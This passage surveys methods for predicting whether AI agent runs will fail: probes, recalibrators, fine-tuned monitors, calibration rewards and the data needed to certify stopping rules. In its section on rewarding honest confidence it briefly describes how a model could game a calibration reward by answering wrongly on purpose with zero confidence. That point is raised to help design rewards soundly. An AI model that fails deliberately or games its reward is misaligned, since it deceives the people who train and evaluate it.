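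A gradient-boosted tree model takes two groups of features from the state machine. The first describes what happened in each state, such as the number of visits, message length and the share of errors. The second measures how unusual the sequence of states was, using the surprise of each transition, −log₂ p. If 80% of edits in earlier runs led to a test and 5% led to another edit, the surprise is 0.32 bits for a test and 4.32 bits for another edit.

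On complete runs from nine datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.703 to 0.941. For SWE-agent it was 0.799, compared with 0.659 for length alone. The state machine contributed only part of this gain. With logistic regression, features tied to its states reached 0.813, and ordinary features of the same action sequence reached 0.793.

These values probably overstate how well the method would predict failure on new tasks, because Cho and colleagues split the data by run rather than by task. The training and test sets very likely shared tasks in the customer-service benchmark that gave the best result, since four models attempted the same tasks there. In a simpler linear model, the most important feature for SWE-agent was whether the run ended with a submission, which is unknown until the run ends.

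Halfway through each SWE-agent run, the AUROC was 0.726. A live monitor could not reproduce this test exactly, because a run's length is unknown until it ends.

They also tried a live alarm that used two simple rules, one of them based on how often the agent repeats a cycle of actions. Its F1 score on SWE-agent was 0.904. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, an alarm that stopped every run would score higher, at 0.914. When the rules raised an alarm, the run failed 85.9% of the time, hardly more than average.

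### A direct comparison with a language model

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, use a much larger set of features. They want to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its result is predictable, whether that is success or failure. At each step, they compute:

- 115 behavioural features, such as the number of edits, the steps since the last test and the types of error so far
- 320 numbers that summarise which words appear in the task, the actions and the environment's replies
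- 82 features of the reference solution and the agent's progress towards it, if the benchmark provides one

Two sets of gradient-boosted trees, trained with LightGBM, predict success and failure separately. Each prefix is weighted by the inverse of its run's length, and Platt scaling calibrates the probabilities. One classifier with two thresholds would probably work as well.

They tested the method on 7,805 runs of SWE-bench Verified by 16 acting models, leaving out one model at a time. A run stopped when either classifier reached a probability of 0.95. They also fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to read the raw text and used it with the same threshold:

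| Predictor | Runs stopped early | Correct among stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, all features | 34.8% | 95.0% |
| Trees without behavioural features | 23.4% | 94.7% |
| Trees without text features | 35.9% | 94.5% |
| Trees without reference features | 32.1% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 18.7% | 90.7% |

The trees stopped nearly twice as many runs as the language model and were more often right. They kept most of this advantage without the reference solution, which a deployed agent would not have. The text features added almost nothing to the behavioural ones.

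This seems to contradict the FailFast results, but the two tests differ. Shi and colleagues trained on other agents' runs of the same benchmark, so their trees could learn which tasks most agents fail. Even without the task description, the commands and file names can reveal the task. Learning which tasks are hard is useful for evaluating a new agent on an old benchmark, but the result does not show how well the trees would work on new tasks.

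The two studies also tested against different competing methods. Wang and colleagues compared FailFast with trees that used only token probabilities, token counts and repetition, rather than over a hundred behavioural features. Shi and colleagues describe their language model only as a fine-tuned judge of the raw text and do not mention test-progress targets or ranking pairs. Neither study shows whether a monitor like FailFast would beat a large set of behavioural features on new tasks. Behavioural features also work with closed models and need no GPU, so they are a sensible baseline to try before fine-tuning a monitor.

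### When to choose a text monitor

One reason to use a text monitor instead of a recalibrator is accuracy, since FailFast caught more failures than AgentStop on the same Qwen3.6-27B runs. A monitor can detect that a test failed or that an edit did not address the error, even when the acting model wrote every token with high confidence. However, FailFast needed far more labelled runs and computation than a recalibrator such as HTC.

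The main reason to choose a text monitor over a probe is that it needs only the log. A probe needs a server that returns hidden states, and its weights fit only one model. A text monitor can continue to work when the developer replaces the acting model, although its alarm threshold may need adjusting. However, a probe can use information that the model never writes down, and Wang and colleagues did not compare FailFast with a probe on the acting model.

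## When the underlying model itself must be fine-tuned

FailFast fine-tunes a small language model that plays no part in the agent's work. Developers can also fine-tune the acting model or a copy of it. Papers often describe these options in similar terms, although they affect the agent very differently:

| Approach | What training changes | Effect on the agent | Extra cost during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
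| Probe or recalibrator | A small classifier | None | Very little computation, but the server must return hidden states or token probabilities |
| Fine-tuned scorer | A language model used only to score runs | None | A second model reads the run |
| Self-reporting agent | The acting model | Any of its actions may change | A few tokens per step, or many if the agent reasons about its confidence |

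A developer can add or replace a probe or a scorer without testing the agent again. Fine-tuning an agent to report on itself produces a new agent, so the developer has to measure its success rate again and refit any predictor that reads its hidden states or token probabilities. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an idea of how much a probe can degrade when the model is trained further, using probes that read information from a model's context. During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792.

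### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The constant α scales BA, the matrix added to W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original until training changes B.

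*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA trains 4.2 million parameters when it adapts two matrices in every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. That is about 0.05% of the model's size, but roughly a thousand times as many parameters as a linear probe on one layer has.

Because W stays intact, a single copy of it in memory can serve both the agent, with the LoRA matrices switched off, and a scorer, with them switched on. The scorer cannot reuse the agent's cached intermediate results, because the LoRA matrices change them, so it has to process the text of the run itself. A scorer as large as the agent's model therefore roughly doubles the computation per token, though reading finished text is faster than generating it. FailFast avoids most of this extra computation by using a much smaller model.

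### Frozen and fine-tuned features in question answering

Kapoor and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison in 2024. It concerns single answers, and the models are now old: LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. They trained three predictors of whether an answer was correct:

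- *Probe*: a small neural network reads the hidden state at the last layer, and the language model's weights stay fixed.
- *LoRA*: the same network reads the same layer, but training also adjusts LoRA matrices inside the language model.
- *LoRA with a prompt*: the text asks whether the answer is correct, and LoRA training adjusts the probabilities of two reply tokens that stand for "no" and "yes".

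Kapoor and colleagues tested on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the answer options. On multiple choice, the probe alone beat untrained baselines such as asking the model for its confidence. Good performance on open-ended answers required fine-tuning, and they found that both LoRA and the prompt mattered.

The probe also transferred poorly from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. LoRA with a prompt transferred well, and even outperformed a probe trained directly on open-ended answers. The open-ended results are more relevant here because agents mostly produce free text and code.

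Fine-tuning worked well only with a penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions. Without the penalty, the average ECE over the six models was 29.9%, and with it 10.8%. The AUROC barely changed, from 70.2% to 71.6%. The results table labels the penalty "KL", but the appendix explains that it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

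JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2.

Here p and q are the next-token distributions of the original and fine-tuned models, and the penalty applies only to answer tokens. Training made about 18 passes over the data, enough for a large model to become overconfident on examples it has memorised. The penalty probably limits this overconfidence.

Ranking also carried over to new subject matter better than calibration did. The training data contained no programming, yet on coding tasks LoRA with a prompt had an AUROC of 0.800 for LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 0.569 when the untuned model was asked the same kind of question. But the ECE was 46.4% with fine-tuning and 41.0% without it. Since LLaMA-2 solved only 3.2% of these tasks, the fine-tuned predictor's average confidence must have been close to one half. A fine-tuned predictor therefore needs new calibration data when the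 success rate changes.

### What the predictors had learned

A predictor can do well by recognising the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, without checking the answer. To measure this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones and kept the original correctness labels, so only the question could help predict the label. LoRA with a prompt, trained on this data, did about as well as the ordinary probe and much worse than when trained on the real answers.

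In another test, they trained classifiers on sentence embeddings (general-purpose vectors that summarise a text) from models that had not answered the questions. On open-ended answers, these classifiers matched the probe on the answering model's own hidden states. Mistral 7B, once trained, also predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these predictors do not depend on information about correctness that only the answering model has. Kadavath and colleagues had suggested the opposite in 2022, because their models did best when judging their own answers. The newer evidence helps developers who work with closed models, since an open model can learn to judge those models' output.

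But it doesn't rule out self-knowledge. The probe read only the last layer, whereas Silva and colleagues' probes for coding agents worked best in the middle layers. Mistral may also have been the better judge simply because it was the stronger model. And two predictors with the same AUROC can rely on different information, so the match with the swapped-answer version does not prove that the probe made no use of the answers.

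### Getting more out of frozen features

Khanmohammadi and colleagues challenge the conclusion that good open-ended performance requires fine-tuning. Their method keeps the language model frozen but tests how stable its choice of each answer token is:

1. Take the final hidden state that produced the token.
2. Find the direction in which a small change lowers the token's probability fastest.
3. Move the hidden state along that direction in five steps of increasing size, and compute the model's new output probabilities each time.
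4. Summarise the response in 75 numbers, such as how large a step it takes before the model prefers another token.
5. Train a small classifier on these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct.

The classifier has fewer than 25,000 weights. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared it with Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA method on newer models. The values are AUROCs, averaged over the subjects of MMLU:

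| Answering model | Multiple choice, LoRA | Multiple choice, frozen | Open-ended, LoRA | Open-ended, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.628 | 0.771 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.648 | 0.816 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.565 | 0.833 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.516 | 0.828 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

The frozen method was clearly better than LoRA on multiple choice. On open-ended answers, LoRA was slightly better for the two smaller models. LoRA scored poorly on Qwen2.5-32B, with an ECE of 45.2% on multiple choice, but this looks more like a training run that went wrong than a limit of fine-tuning.

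Ordinary probes did no better than chance in these tests, and this too probably reflects a training problem. With 100 to 200 questions per subject, the AUROC of a predictor that assigned random scores would vary by about 4 to 6 points between subjects. The probes' AUROC on open-ended questions varied by only about 1 point, which is possible only if they gave nearly every answer the same score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about well-trained probes, but it does show that a frozen model can provide a much better signal than those probes extracted.

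A simpler option is a nonlinear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that linear probes lost accuracy when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering. In one such test, a nonlinear probe recovered part of the loss, raising AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. But long reasoning hurt nonlinear probes more than linear ones when the target was the share of correct attempts instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

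### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for a correct answer and ignores how confident it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = y − (q − y)²,

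where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score, the best confidence to state is the true chance of success. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

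Rewarding calibration alone would be dangerous, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0. The same problem arises if the reward for correctness is kept but log loss replaces the squared error. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. An agent can nearly always fail on purpose, so anyone who designs such a reward needs to check that doing so doesn't score higher than an honest attempt.

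Damani and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same questions, using Qwen2.5-7B. One set of models trained on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE:

| Predictor | HotpotQA | Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.26 |
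| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.26 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.13 |
| Separate fine-tuned 7B classifier | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.10 |
| RLCR | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.21 | 0.67, 0.10 |

The fine-tuned classifier beat the probe by 0.11 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on mathematics, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion. But the probe again read only the last layer, and the classifier started from the base model rather than the one that had produced the answers, so the gap reflects more than the difference between frozen and fine-tuned features.

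RLCR and the classifier each did better on one of the two training domains. RLCR's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar datasets, though its ECE of 0.21 there is still poor.

Plain token probabilities had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA. Their ECE was 0.36. Platt scaling can largely correct this kind of error, but the comparison did not include a rescaled version. On mathematics, token probabilities were almost useless. A recalibrator is therefore worth testing before any fine-tuning, but it may fail completely.

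RLCR was nearly as accurate on HotpotQA as ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% versus 63.0%). Responses grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, responses were 113 tokens long, but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning improved calibration further on mathematics, but it lowered accuracy on five unrelated datasets to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still recommends such a stage, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence levels that the model already produces. A model that nearly always outputs 95% rarely outputs 40%, so training rarely reinforces the lower figure even when it would receive a higher reward. Anyone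 who adds this stage should also test the model on tasks outside the training data.

Other methods change what the model is trained to report. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) does not require the model to state a number. It uses LoRA to make the model's token distribution more uncertain where its predicted token is wrong and less uncertain where it is right. For Llama-2-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.581 to 0.696. Outcome labels alone would not be enough to train this way, because the loss compares every token with a reference answer, which recorded agent runs usually lack.

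### Agents that report their own confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect of tools on stated confidence depends on the tool. A 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence on HotpotQA questions it got wrong rose from 0.859 without tools to 0.967 after training with a search tool. On mathematics problems it got wrong, the average fell from 0.971 to 0.890 after training with a code interpreter. Search results can make a wrong answer look well supported, while an error message from running code is obvious.

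They then trained search agents with calibration rewards and pointed out a weakness of the RLCR reward. At a confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers both earn 0. This doesn't change the best strategy, but it weakens the incentive to improve on hard tasks. If an agent honestly reports its success rate p, its expected reward is p², so raising p from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under an ordinary reward. Success rates on many agent benchmarks are in this range.

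Xuan and colleagues' alternative pays 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, so that any correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. The two constants need to be equal. Otherwise the best confidence to state is

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which is 0.67 instead of 0.5 for an even chance if β₁ is twice β₂.

With such rewards, the ECE fell by up to 68% relative to the baselines, and accuracy remained competitive. The temperature-scaling baseline used a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of a fitted one, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in ECE simple recalibration could have achieved. The AUROC also rose by up to 17%, which no single temperature could have achieved.

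These search agents state their confidence once, with the final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an agent that states its chance of eventual success after every action. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA matrices of rank 32, trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld. Training took 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round, or 2,880 runs in total. The reward combined the run's outcome with the squared error of each stated confidence.

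Training with four versions of the reward lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Most of this improvement came from learning that the agent usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054.

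The ranking did improve over the first three steps, with the AUROC rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent trained without the calibration reward. But the agent had mainly become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It showed no detectable improvement in telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, though only 7 to 13 tasks were available for that comparison.

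The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% on ALFWorld but rose from 14.6% to 26.2% on TextWorld. On TextWorld, the agent also became somewhat better at telling attempts at the same task apart in the first few steps. The higher success rate is welcome, but it shows that this kind of training can change the agent considerably.

### No direct comparison on agent runs

No study appears to have trained both a probe and a fine-tuned copy of the acting model on the same agent runs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compares stated confidence with token entropy and run length, but not with a hidden-state probe. Ruan and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned predictor.

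Frozen features may be enough for someone who only needs a predictor for one agent in one environment, even though they were found to be too weak for open-ended work. Ruan and colleagues' linear probes, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round on TextCraft. These probes had two advantages over Kapoor and colleagues': they read a layer chosen for the purpose, and they made predictions for one environment at a time.

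However, those probes may mainly have recognised hard tasks. The swapped-answer test suggests the same problem, since the question alone was enough to match a frozen probe. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, within a single task, early predictions from both published monitors and probes were close to chance. Fine-tuning cannot help if the early steps contain no sign of how the run will end.

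### Deciding whether to fine-tune

The evidence supports trying the cheaper options first, roughly in this order:

1. **Decide who has to state the confidence.** Training the acting model is necessary only if the estimate must be part of the agent's own output, for example because nothing else can run alongside it. This requires the model's weights, an environment for thousands of practice runs, and a new evaluation of the agent. If users merely need to see a number, an external predictor can supply it.
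2. **Check access.** With open weights, start with a probe and a recalibrator. If only the text is available, a fine-tuned scorer is useful but not strictly necessary, because behavioural features or the frozen hidden states of another open model may be enough.
3. **Count the labelled runs and the tasks they cover.** With a few hundred runs, a strongly penalised regression on frozen features is the safer choice. Fine-tuning becomes worth testing at around a thousand labelled examples, the point at which Kapoor and colleagues saw it beat simpler baselines. Many steps from the same few tasks do not count as many examples.
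4. **Find out what is wrong with the cheap predictor.** If it ranks runs well but its probabilities are off, use Platt scaling, since fine-tuning would be a waste. If the ranking is poor, try the middle layers, an average over tokens and a small nonlinear probe.
5. **Consider how different future runs will be.** Fine-tuning is most useful when the predictor has to handle new formats or subjects, where the frozen probes of both Kapoor and colleagues and Damani and colleagues did badly. Set aside some labelled runs of the new kind for calibration as well.
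6. **Test the fine-tuned scorer against the best frozen predictor.** Use tasks that neither has seen, and include repeated attempts at the same task. A scorer as large as the agent has to save more computation than its own reading of every run consumes, so a gain of one or two points in AUROC will rarely justify it.

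## How many labelled trajectories are needed

A developer uses labelled runs to train a predictor, calibrate its probabilities, test it and, if a stopping rule comes with a guarantee, certify that guarantee. Each use has its own minimum number of runs, and certification needs runs that were not used to build the rule. For a small predictor, training rarely needs the most runs.

### Learning curves

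Small predictors can learn from a few hundred runs. Zhang and colleagues trained HTC, their 48-feature recalibrator, on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs and compared it with five more flexible models. An LSTM and a transformer read the raw sequence of token probabilities, while a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees and a Gaussian process used HTC's features. HTC had a lower average error throughout this range, and its results varied much less.

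The flexible models have too many weights for so few outcomes. The LSTM's layer sizes imply about 21,000 weights (the paper reports 4,000 to 6,000), while HTC has 49, including the constant. Even 49 can be too many for a benchmark as small as GAIA, which had 165 runs, the fewest of the eight. On GAIA, the L1 penalty kept only about five features and reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.620 for the L2 penalty. This was the largest gain from L1 over L2 on any benchmark.

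Fine-tuning a language model takes more data. Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000 and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat simpler baselines on open-ended questions. Adding more answers improved results further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000, and 1,000 worked almost as well as 20,000.

These numbers do not apply directly to agents. The model answered each question once, so 1,000 answers covered 1,000 different questions, but 1,000 agent runs may cover only 100 tasks.

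### More attempts at the same tasks

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the tasks stay the same and the number of attempts grows. They trained FailFast on 3, 6 or 11 runs of each of 350 tasks, or 1,050, 2,100 and 3,850 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of failed runs caught:

| Acting model and limit on false aborts | 3 runs per task | 6 runs per task | 11 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
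| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% | 33.6 | 34.0 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 47.9 | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 67.6 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 40.7 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 60.5 | 57.5 | 68.3 |

Doubling the data from 3 to 6 runs per task barely helped, while going from 6 to 11 often helped a lot. This is odd, because adding data normally helps less as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater variety of failures in the training data. More runs also produce more mixed tasks for FailFast's ranking pairs, but this should have helped between 3 and 6 runs as well.

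Part of the jump may be chance. Only 167 of the Qwen3.6-27B test runs failed, so a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points even if those runs are independent. The comparison may also favour the version with 11 runs per task, because Wang and colleagues deployed that version and may have chosen other settings with it in mind. The experiment suggests that extra runs per task can help, but it doesn't show how many are enough.

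### Why runs of the same task count for less

An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so a second run of the same task adds less information than a run of a new task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this effect as the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. An ICC of 0 means the runs are effectively independent, and an ICC of 1 means every run of a task ends the same way.

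With m runs of each task, the variance of an average, such as the agent's success rate, is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The 1 stands for the run's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 runs of the task. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For 800 runs and an ICC of 0.7:

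| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 8 runs each | 5.9 | 136 |
| 200 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.1 | 258 |
| 400 tasks, 2 runs each | 1.7 | 471 |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 1.0 | 800 |

Ruan and colleagues used the 100-task design for TextCraft and the 200-task design for WebShop. At this ICC of 0.7, 100 tasks cannot provide more information than about 143 independent runs (100/0.7), however many times the agent repeats each task.

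An ICC of 0.7 is realistic. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report counts that allow a rough estimate from LiveClawBench, where 17 models made three attempts at each of 134 tasks. Of the 6,834 pairs of attempts by the same model at the same task, 1,000 (14.6%) had different outcomes. With a failure rate of 58.2%, two unrelated runs would differ 48.7% of the time, so the ICC is 1 − 14.6/48.7, or 0.70. Part of this correlation reflects differences between the models, but the same calculation gives about 0.76 for a collection of SWE-rebench coding runs from a single model, assuming an equal number of attempts per task.

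The formula applies to averages and does not give the effective amount of training data. If a probe mainly learns which tasks are hard, eight runs of one task teach it little more than one run does. The extra runs are valuable if the probe learns signs of trouble that differ between attempts, and it may need those runs to separate such signs from task difficulty. Wang and colleagues varied only the number of attempts, while the other two learning curves come from varying the number of questions. None of these experiments compared adding attempts with adding questions under the same budget.

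### Larger monitors and data diversity

A larger monitor doesn't make up for having few tasks. Vasudev and colleagues trained four versions of a monitor with 14 billion parameters on the same data as their 0.6-billion-parameter one:

| Monitor | LoRA rank | Learning rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.936 |
| 14B, same settings | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.905 |
| 14B, slower training | 16 | 0.00005 | 0.927 |
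| 14B, more trainable weights | 64 | 0.00005 | 0.752 |
| 14B, fewer trainable weights | 8 | 0.00002 | 0.901 |

The rank-64 version did no better than chance on GLM-4.7 runs, with an AUROC of 0.509. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training data, not the size of the model, limited performance.

The paper gives two sizes for that data, 7,636 steps and about 4,000 examples. The split does not explain the difference, because 80% of the tasks were used for training and 80% of 7,636 is about 6,100. Both figures overstate the variety of the data, because there were only 158 training tasks.

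Data diversity could plausibly explain this, but the experiment did not vary it. The best 14B version trailed the small monitor by only 0.009, too small a gap to mean much with 21 test tasks. With 350 training tasks, Wang and colleagues' 4B monitor also did no better than their 0.6B one. A developer with a few hundred tasks should therefore collect more before trying a larger monitor.

### Calibration needs few runs, but checking it needs more

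Platt scaling fits only two parameters. By the large-sample approximation used earlier for HTC, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, so fitting both adds about 0.01 with 100 independent runs and 0.005 with 200. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 answers, far more than fitting a single temperature requires.

The approximation doesn't hold if one outcome is rare. At a success rate of 5%, 200 runs contain about ten successes, and the predicted success rate could easily be off by a third. It is safer to plan for a minimum number of runs with the rarer outcome, such as 40 or 50, than for a total number of runs.

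Verifying the calibration takes more data because ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Even if the predictions are perfect, the success rate in each bin will differ from the mean prediction by chance. With n runs in a bin and a true success rate p, the average size of this gap is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose p is close to 20% in every bin. With 200 runs in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 1,000 runs, its ECE would still be about 0.03. A developer who measures an ECE of 0.07 on 200 runs therefore can't tell whether the predictor is miscalibrated. The Brier score does not have this bias, though it is also noisy in a small sample.

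### Testing on mixed tasks

To test whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one, the developer needs mixed tasks. The formula in the discussion of data splits gives the chance that a task is mixed, and for hard tasks this chance rises slowly with the number of attempts:

| Success rate on the task | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
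| 20% | 32% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | >99% |

Agents solve many tasks on every attempt or on none, so real collections contain fewer mixed tasks than the average success rate suggests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied five collections, in which between 21.9% and 40.6% of model-task pairs were mixed. For example, ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks gave 203 mixed tasks for Laguna-XS.2 and 174 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

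The number of mixed tasks determines the minimum detectable effect, usually defined as the smallest true effect that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 80% of the time. This effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

The standard error follows from a classical result. If a predictor guesses at random, its AUROC on one task with a failures and b successes has variance

(a + b + 1) / (12ab).

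With five failures and five successes, the standard deviation is 0.19. With nine of one outcome and one of the other, it is 0.32. If all the mixed splits of ten attempts are equally common, the typical value is 0.24, and averaging over M mixed tasks divides it by √M:

| Mixed tasks | Minimum detectable difference from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.095 |
| 140 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.030 |

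A test with 50 mixed tasks would thus usually miss a true within-task AUROC of 0.55. Even 140 would not be quite enough.

Running only two attempts per task is inefficient. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer can run 1,000 attempts in total. The minimum detectable effect is then 0.11 with two attempts per task, 0.08 with five, and about 0.075 with ten or twenty. Five to ten attempts per task are a good compromise, since fewer attempts per task also let the developer cover a wider range of tasks.

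Vasudev and colleagues compared paired attempts on only 11 and 8 mixed tasks, and they estimate that a proper study would need at least 50. By the standard calculation, 50 tasks are enough if the monitor picks the right attempt about 70% of the time, but about 85 are needed if it does so 65% of the time.

Testing whether an intervention makes the agent more successful requires a separate experiment that runs the agent with and without the intervention. For such an experiment, Vasudev and colleagues put the minimum detectable change in success rate at 12 percentage points for 30 tasks with three attempts each, 5 points for 100 tasks and 4 points for 202 tasks.

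### Certifying a stopping rule

A stopping rule can end runs that would have succeeded, so a developer may want to promise that, say, at least 98% of successful runs survive. To support this promise, Ruan and colleagues freeze the rule and apply it to new, complete runs that never influenced it, counting only the successful ones.

Suppose the rule stops none of n successful runs. If its true survival rate is v, the probability of this result is vⁿ, assuming the runs are independent. At 95% confidence, the developer can reject any v for which this probability is below 0.05. The lowest survival rate that remains possible is

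v = 0.05^(1/n).

A rule that never stops a run gets the best possible result on n successes, so no rule can get a stronger certificate from them, however good its predictor is. With 114 successes, the highest possible guarantee is about 97.4%.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln v. If the rule does stop a successful run in the sample, the exact binomial calculation requires more successes:

| Promised survival | Successes needed, none stopped | Successes needed, one stopped | Total runs at a 20% success rate, none stopped |
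|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 145 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 295 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 745 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1,495 |

The last column is the number of successes divided by the success rate, so it gives only the average number of runs needed. To have a 95% chance of getting 149 successes, the developer needs about 840 runs. The developer can also keep collecting runs until the 149th success, as long as the decision to continue does not depend on which successes the rule would have stopped. Adjusting the rule after a failed certification and retesting it on the same runs would invalidate the guarantee.

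The same arithmetic restricts the choice of thresholds before certification. Ruan and colleagues require each threshold to pass a similar test on a calibration set with 20% of the tasks. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, so the calibration set contained about 21 successes. So few successes can support a survival rate of at most 87%, which rules out all but the loosest of their settings for each check. At the four overall targets, from 90% to 97%, the rule saved only 2.4–4.3% of the computation. It saved 5.5–19.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B, which had 250 successes, but that model's probe also ranked runs better.

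Repeated attempts at the same task weaken a certificate. If 149 successes come from 30 tasks and the predictor treats all runs of a task alike, there are only 30 independent observations, which support a certificate of about 90% rather than 98%. The safest design is to run the agent once on each of many new tasks, drawn from the same source as the tasks it will face in use.

### A worked data budget

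A hypothetical agent repairs failed software builds. It succeeds in 20% of runs, each run costs $0.60 on average, and a program checks the result. The developer wants a linear probe, calibrated probabilities, a test on mixed tasks, and a certificate that the stopping rule lets at least 95% of the runs that would succeed finish.

| Purpose | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Expected successes | Cost |
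|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on mixed tasks | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 480 | $1,440 |
| Calibration and choice of threshold | 300 | 1 | 300 | 60 | $180 |
| Certification | 1,170 | 1 | 1,170 | 234 | $702 |
| Total | 1,770 | | 3,870 | 774 | $2,322 |

The developer can use the same runs for both training and testing through cross-validation by task. If the ICC is 0.7 and the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for rates that vary between tasks), about 24% of the 300 tasks will be mixed. With these 73 tasks, the developer can detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.59 or higher. Detecting 0.55 would require about 240 mixed tasks and nearly 8,000 runs, which would cost about $4,700. If the developer skips the test on mixed tasks, one run on each of 400 tasks would be a reasonable training set and would cost $240.

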